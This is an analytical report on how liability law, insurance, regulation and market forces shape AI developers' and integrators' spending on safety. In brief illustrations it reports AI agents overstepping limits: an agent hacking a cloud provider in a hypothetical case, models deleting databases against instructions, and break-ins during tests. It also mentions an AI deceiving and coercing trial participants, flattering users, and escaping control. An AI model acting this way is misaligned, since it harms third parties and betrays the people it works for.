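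Minimums for both firms avoid the problem, and in the last row, both are better off than with no rules. Each firm gains when the other spends more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do it. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for it.

The example fixes the developer's share of revenue at half, but in the paper the firms bargain over the share once they know the rules. An integrator that expected to keep only 0.19 would push for a better deal. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed share that leaves both firms with some revenue, at least one weak rule backfires. They find the same effect in simulations of several standard ways of bargaining. The effect shrinks as the developer's share falls. If the developer received a quarter of the revenue, only minimums between 1.75 and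 2 would backfire.

A firm that meets a minimum standard has no further reason to improve, while a firm that is liable for every accident gains whenever it can prevent one for less than it would cost. Negligence is closer to a minimum standard, since a firm that takes the care a court expects owes nothing. If courts required such care of integrators but nothing of developers, developers might also do less to improve safety.

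### Why another analysis finds no backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that serves several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear all the costs of accidents. The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for, and each agency then bargains with it over the fee for using the model. After that, the agencies pay for any safety training of their own and compete for customers.

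The developer still has a reason to spend on safety, although accidents cost it nothing directly. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer can charge them more for it. One round of safety training serves every agency, so the return grows with the number of agencies that buy the model. With enough customers, the developer may do so much safety training that the agencies do none themselves.

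The developer may still spend too little, because it pays for all of its training and collects only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that the agencies may be willing, as a group, to pay for more training, but each negotiates only its own fee. The 200 integrators faced the same difficulty. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, partly because a safer service wins customers from rivals.

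Developers mostly charge integrators by the token, the small unit of text in which they usually measure use. The developer spends more on safety if it charges a subscription instead. A charge per token makes each extra sale more expensive for the agency, so the agency uses the model less and the developer earns less from improving it.

In this analysis, a minimum standard for the agencies' finished products never leads the developer to spend less on safety, and a minimum standard for the developer's own model doesn't reduce overall safety. However, very strict rules may lead agencies to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market.

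Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use simpler cost assumptions and don't model competition or bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain looks especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on a share of revenue before the developer builds anything. If a rule then forces the integrator to spend more, the developer keeps its share and pays none of the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has built the model. The fee depends on what the agency gains after paying for its own safety work, so a developer that reduces the cost of that work can charge for part of the saving.

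A change to the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose r is still 4 and the costs are the same, but the firms agree on a fixed fee after the developer has built its part, splitting equally what the integrator earns after its own costs. Without rules, the developer builds to a safety level of 1 and the final level is 3. A requirement on the integrator alone therefore has no effect if it is below 3. If the requirement is 3.5, the developer raises its level to about 1.17, because any safety it supplies spares the integrator expensive work.

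Real developers usually set prices at release, when they know roughly how good the model is, which is closer to Tsoy's version. But they charge most customers the same published price, whether or not a customer has to meet a strict safety rule. And a small integrator won't pay for an improvement it can't see. A backfire seems most likely where a contract fixes the price for years while the developer keeps changing the model.

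### What liability would change

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for some of the accidents. If the law merely moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety spending and profits don't change, and the developer raises its fees to cover the new cost. Much as in Coase's result, this happens because everyone can bargain freely.

Liability for losses that neither firm previously paid for does change spending on safety. It pushes spending up because each accident costs the firms more, so preventing it is worth more. It also pushes spending down because the business becomes less profitable, so the agencies do less of it and everyone has less to gain from making it safer. The first effect is stronger if safety training can prevent most of the newly covered losses, and the second is stronger if most of them would happen however much the firms spent.

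If this is right, making somebody pay for losses that victims now bear would matter more for safety than changing how the developer and integrator split the shopkeeper's $300,000. In the example of the misdirected payments, these losses would include the $900,000 that clients lost because of the integrator's caps.

That conclusion may not always apply, however, because Tsoy assumes in this appendix that the developer and each agency negotiate the agency's safety spending along with the fee. An integrator that accepts standard terms with a click negotiates neither, so moving liability to the developer could change the developer's spending, because no bargain had already given the developer the right incentive.

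The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer as developers add training data, so his results can't show whether fees would lead a developer to guard against a rare disaster, which might cost more than the developer could pay.

### Evidence of what firms do

No study measures how liability affects AI developers' spending on safety. Developers don't publish comparable safety budgets, and it is hard to say what belongs in one, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Developers also sell much the same models around the world, so a change in European law may affect their safety spending everywhere, which leaves researchers few unaffected developers for comparison.

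Integrators would be easier to study than developers. A researcher could compare integrators that sell only in the EU with those that sell only in the United States, before and after the new product liability rules take effect. The comparison would show how liability affects integrators' precautions, though not developers'.

Older studies of other industries suggest that firms respond to liability, but not always by making safer products. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs did more product research as those costs rose, while very high costs had the opposite effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that a firm's ability to pay damages affects its behaviour.

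The supply chain for medical implants is a closer match to the one for AI. Plastics suppliers sold a general-purpose material to firms that made risky products from it, much as model developers sell general-purpose models. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reported in 2022 that a surge in lawsuits against these suppliers greatly reduced new patents for implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for plastics. Patents measure innovation, so the study doesn't show whether implants became safer.

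Some AI companies have changed their products after being sued. Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued it. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, shortly after the parents of another teenager sued it. Newspapers and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Both companies dealt directly with users, so neither could leave the claims to an integrator.

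*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that staff use current and expected regulation to argue for more investment in responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues want policymakers to take advantage of that effect. But most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff find persuasive than of how much companies spend as a result.

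### Reputation

A developer can lose customers over a failure even if it owes no damages. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days because users complained, before any court could have ordered it to. *Operational Agency* reports that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures as a reason to choose them, though it doesn't measure whether they spend more as a result.

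Reputation works well as an incentive when many people see a failure and know who was responsible. That was true of GPT-4o, which changed for everyone at once, but it is much less true of an agent that floods one shop. The shopkeeper may know only the property manager's name, and the property manager will blame the integrator. When SaaStr described the deletion of its database, it mostly blamed Replit, although the model had also ignored a plain instruction.

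Reputation also gives developers less reason to fix faults that every model has. If all the leading models sometimes ignore instructions, an accident caused by this makes customers warier of agents in general but gives them no reason to switch models. Every developer loses a little business that none can win back alone.

### Competition for business customers

Business customers have better information than the public and more money at stake. An integrator can run the same 200 heating tests on three models and buy the one that fails least often. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to reduce common failures, which make their models worse products as well as more dangerous. A developer whose model ignored instructions in 15% of cases would soon lose its integrators to a competitor whose model ignored them in 1%.

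Rare failures are much harder to compare. Suppose one model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks and another once in 2,000. By the usual statistical standards, an integrator would need about 47,000 test runs of each to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, and would have to repeat them for each new version. Few small integrators will do that, so a developer that halves such a risk may gain almost no customers, even though an agent that handles a million tasks a year would make 500 fewer dangerous mistakes.

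Competition can also work against safety by rewarding speed. When developers release new models every few months, one that delays a release by six weeks to fix a rare fault may lose customers who would never have noticed the fault. In an extension of his analysis, Tsoy finds that adding rival developers lowers the fees but leaves safety spending the same. That finding may be too optimistic because the extension doesn't include a race to release first.

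Even well-informed customers care mainly about their own losses. An integrator whose insurance covers floods, or whose contracts make its clients bear the cost of payment errors, will pay less for a model that prevents those losses. Competition then gives the developer less reason to reduce those risks, however good the integrator's tests are.

### Regulation

Lawmakers have mostly aimed their rules for model developers at catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires the biggest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers only certain causes, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and models that escape control.

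New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which should make it harder for developers to promise precautions and then skip them. But a developer can comply with all three laws without making an agent less likely to pay the wrong supplier, because the laws don't limit how often agents can fail at ordinary tasks.

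The maximum fines are also modest for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The fines are for breaching the safety rules and don't rise with the losses of integrators or their clients. The laws may affect safety spending more through publicity and by giving safety staff a legal reason to ask for money.

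Some spending to reduce catastrophic risks should also prevent smaller accidents. For example, training a model not to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task could help prevent both break-ins like those during Anthropic's tests and deletions like the one at PocketOS. It would do little to prevent simple errors, such as misreading a thermostat.

The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those with large-scale effects, and can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they don't. Most developers of general-purpose models must also give integrators documentation of what their models can and can't do. That could help prices work as Coase described, because an integrator can pay extra for reliability only if it knows which model is more reliable.

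The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate and robust, but it places this duty mainly on the provider of the finished system, which is usually the integrator. This resembles the rule that backfired in the game studied by Laufer and colleagues, where only the integrator had to meet a minimum. A developer could respond by leaving more of the safety work to integrators, although it would still have to compete for their business. The product liability directive encourages developers to do more of that work themselves, but only for the kinds of harm it covers, which don't include unfair rejection by a hiring agent.

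## Proposals to make developers bear more of the loss

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main ways to change what developers pay when agents cause harm. Three would move losses to developers or make sure they can pay. The fourth would excuse developers that met an agreed standard.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | Losses covered | What the developer would do differently |
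|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or product liability | A defect in the model or, in some versions, any catastrophe it causes | Developer | Anything from financial loss to mass deaths, depending on the bill | Fix more faults before release and charge more for risky uses |
| Compulsory insurance | An accident that was, or could easily have been, a catastrophe | Developer's insurer, up to a limit | Catastrophic harm to outsiders | Satisfy an insurer before release |
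| Liability that follows control | A missing precaution that a firm could have taken | Whichever firm controlled the risk | Mostly what negligence law covers now | Train models to follow instructions and disclose known faults |
| Protection for audited firms | Failure to meet the standard | Developer if it failed, otherwise the victim or another firm | Whatever claims the protection doesn't block | Pass the audit and publish more |

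### Strict liability in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced by US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let victims sue an AI system's developer in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, meaning the developer would pay even if it had taken every possible care. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover losses that product liability law normally leaves out, such as the ten payments to one plumber.

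Under strict liability, a victim still has to show that a defect caused the harm. The bill makes this easier by letting a court infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, unless something else was solely to blame. That could be enough for an agent that freezes a flat, but it wouldn't show whether the defect was in the agent or in the model inside it.

The bill would also stop a developer from enforcing any contract term that "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers, which would probably include a $20,000 cap on a $300,000 loss. A deployer that has to pay because the developer is insolvent or out of reach could seek the money back from the developer. But the bill doesn't mention indemnities that integrators give developers. An integrator that has promised to defend the developer might still have to pay the whole sum, unless a court treated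 that promise as an unreasonable limit too. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that make others indemnify the developer.

A common objection is that firms further down the chain would take less care if developers paid. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would have to dismiss the property manager from the case if the developer was present and solvent, unless the property manager had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. Never checking the empty flats would not count as either, so it would not prevent the dismissal. The integrator would get less protection, because the bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, and the integrator did that when it built the agent.

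It is unclear whether the shopkeeper could sue under the bill. Its headings mention a remedy for "harm to business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. If the shop is a company, it might have no claim.

wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* records no action on the bill since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, though PolicyRisk lists two more senators who joined as sponsors in March 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

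Several newer proposals are at an even earlier stage or cover less:

- Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7.
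- A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty on developers to design against "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

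The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft has slim prospects. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, reports that President Trump called the government's existing powers sufficient.

### A rule that keeps integrators careful

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) better addresses the worry about carelessness. It would make a developer pay, however careful the developer had been, if its system did something that would be negligent, a tort or a crime if a human adult did it. But the developer would not pay if the user, or a firm that had adapted the system, had intended the conduct or negligently caused it.

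A human caretaker who turned off the heating in a frost, against clear instructions, would be negligent, so the flood passes the first test. Under the bill, the developer would owe nothing if the integrator had carelessly left out the frost rule, but all $300,000 if the integrator had built sensible safeguards and the model had got around them. The integrator would therefore still have a strong reason to add the rule.

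The drawback is that the rule is all or nothing. A developer that was 30% at fault would escape this liability by showing that the integrator was careless too. If the integrator was bankrupt, the shopkeeper would then have to rely on existing law. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* lists the bill as in committee and records no later step.

Business groups opposed the bill. Gilrein (2026), writing for the trade association TechNet, objected that lawmakers usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use it. That is a good reason not to blame the developer for a missing frost rule, which the bill already avoids, but a weaker reason to excuse the developer when its model defeats a sound rule.

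Developers would also raise their prices. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, and 200 of them run heating agents that each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $300,000 flood. Paying for every flood would cost the developer $600,000 a year on average, or $60 per customer. If it knew which customers ran heating agents, it could instead charge each of those 200 an extra $3,000. Neither increase would close the market. The objection that liability would do so is stronger when one fault can cause thousands of losses at once, because the developer would then need large reserves, as an insurer does.

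Open-weight models are harder to fit into any of these rules, because their developers earn no fees from them and can't withdraw them after an accident. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer liable for five years after release for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use or modified version of the model. American firms might then stop releasing their strongest models, while foreign developers beyond the reach of US courts kept releasing theirs. The AI LEAD Act would instead let victims claim from the deployer whatever an absent developer would have owed. That would give businesses a reason to choose models from firms that can pay, but it could also leave a small business liable for a fault in a model it didn't train.

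The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. One flood would fall far short of that, but the bill would also count total harm over twelve months, so a faulty update that caused about 3,400 such floods in a year might qualify.

### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Some catastrophes would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working, so nobody could collect damages afterwards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposes that strict liability should both compensate victims and make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

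In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the hundred people as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation.

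American courts would have trouble with such an award. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax that requirement. The size of the award is also a problem. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times the compensation. Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples.

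The 0.2% estimate is a bigger problem, because no expert can yet tell a jury whether the true figure is 0.2% or 0.02%. At 0.02%, the developer should pay $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that any safety regulation rests on a similar guess, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can revise a rule after a wrong guess, whereas a developer has to pay a final judgment.

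The sum also reflects the full risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and that might itself bankrupt the developer. Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes setting the highest damages for small harms that a firm can't prevent without also reducing the larger risk.

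### When the developer can't pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $5 billion of assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $5 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $5 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the developer. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and making its liability stricter doesn't help, since it already stands to lose everything.

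How many developers would be unable to pay for a disaster depends on its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout's 2025 article, considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that amount. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid only if investors gave them more money. Both have since raised large sums, but none of these firms could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

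### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model, or to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside for victims. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system modeled on the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and it would have to insure that liability.

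Making only one firm liable is called channelling, and it makes insurance cheaper. If victims of a $1 billion accident could sue the developer, the integrator and the client, three insurers might each have to keep $1 billion available for the same event. If liability were channelled to the developer, only its insurer would have to keep that money available.

Trout expects that insurers would need to study how models fail and inspect developers, because they have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set prices. Nuclear insurers already send engineers to power stations. The nuclear utilities' own insurer also requires its members to belong to an industry body, which once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing the board and the regulator warnings that managers had ignored. Insurance also makes overconfident developers pay for a risk now, even if they don't believe in it.

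Weil disagrees with the nuclear model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would therefore leave the public with the risk that developers most need to reduce. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a legal cap well above what the developer owns, backed by insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability. This works only as far as insurers can pay, and Trout envisages government backing beyond that point. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

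Channelling also frees integrators from paying for the worst accidents. Trout cites research finding that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. But an integrator can still increase the risk by giving an agent dangerous access, so the insurer would need to make the developer police its customers.

A uniform insurance requirement could drive small developers out of the market. Trout's later article assumes that American property and casualty insurance costs on average 2% to 3% of the amount covered. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, while Cohere's annualised revenue at the time was about $100 million. Weil would avoid this by requiring more insurance only as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor put up enough of its own capital couldn't release the model.

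Trout has since changed position on why insurance is needed, concluding in the 2025 article that racing for customers, overconfidence and safety research that rivals can copy matter at least as much as an inability to pay. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If so, a bond would achieve little, and the benefit would have to come from insurers monitoring developers. Trout therefore favours a specialised insurer, possibly one that the developers own together, and would not let a developer rely on its own insurance company. Trout works for AIUC, which arranges AI insurance, but the company didn't fund the research.

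None of this would pay for an ordinary flood.

### Liability that follows control

Another approach makes each firm responsible for the risks it can control. IMDA's group in Singapore tested this on a hypothetical case. Alice asks her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The file with her card details is on a cloud provider's servers, which are down for maintenance, so the agent hacks in. The hack causes a longer outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

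| Party | What it controls | Precautions it could have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety tests, limits on the model | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where it fails |
| Tool supplier | The software that operates the browser | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful |
| Integrator | The agent's design, instructions and approval steps | Test for unsafe actions and give Alice ways to supervise |
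| Alice | The task and its limits | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive steps, which she did |
| Cloud provider | Its own security | Meet industry standards, which it did |

Everyone in the table may have taken reasonable care, and the hack could still have happened. If liability depended on missing precautions, the cloud provider and its customers would then bear the loss. Some members of the group therefore favoured strict liability shared between firms in the chain. Others objected that this treats a careful developer the same as a careless one. Supporters replied that both knew agents were unpredictable when they released them.

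The group also discussed compromises but recommended none of them. These included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer sales, capping the amount of liability, and covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The group's members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, though they didn't speak for their companies.

Control can also shift with access rules. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a person's online account. Take the property manager's account with the thermostat company:

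- If the thermostat company decides, it can keep dangerous agents out, but it can also block useful ones to protect its own business.
- If the property manager decides, the agent's supplier has too little reason to prevent harm to others.
- Under certification, the thermostat company must admit agents that pass set tests for security, record-keeping and limits on access, and may refuse the rest.

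Zhang and Xu favour certification, and their illustrative simulations support it under the values they chose. If liability followed control, a thermostat company required to admit a certified agent should owe less for harm the agent caused than one that chose to admit it. But Zhang and Xu model the agent's supplier as a single firm, so their model doesn't divide the loss between developer and integrator.

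### Protection for firms that pass an audit

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal claims if it meets set conditions. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes one that offers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. A developer that fears lawsuits has reason to write down as little as possible about its model's faults. With this protection, it can tell integrators what it knows.

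Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act is a weaker version. NBC News reported that it would shield developers from many civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, without requiring an audit. California's SB 813, which didn't pass in 2025, was closer to the full idea. It would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims if they had a certificate from an approved private body.

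This protection would come at victims' expense. If the standard required a model to follow 98% of clear instructions, a developer whose model scored 98.5% would owe the shopkeeper nothing and would gain no further protection by reaching 99.5%. The standard could also fall behind the technology, and a developer that pays its own auditor may get a lenient one.

A narrower safe harbour would avoid some of this. It could block only punitive damages, or make the victim prove more without ending the claim. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court may count a developer's compliance with safety rules in its favour and still find the product defective. The Rhode Island bill is much more generous to developers. It would give them a complete defence, even against claims under existing law, if the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Some victims could therefore have fewer rights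 than they do now.
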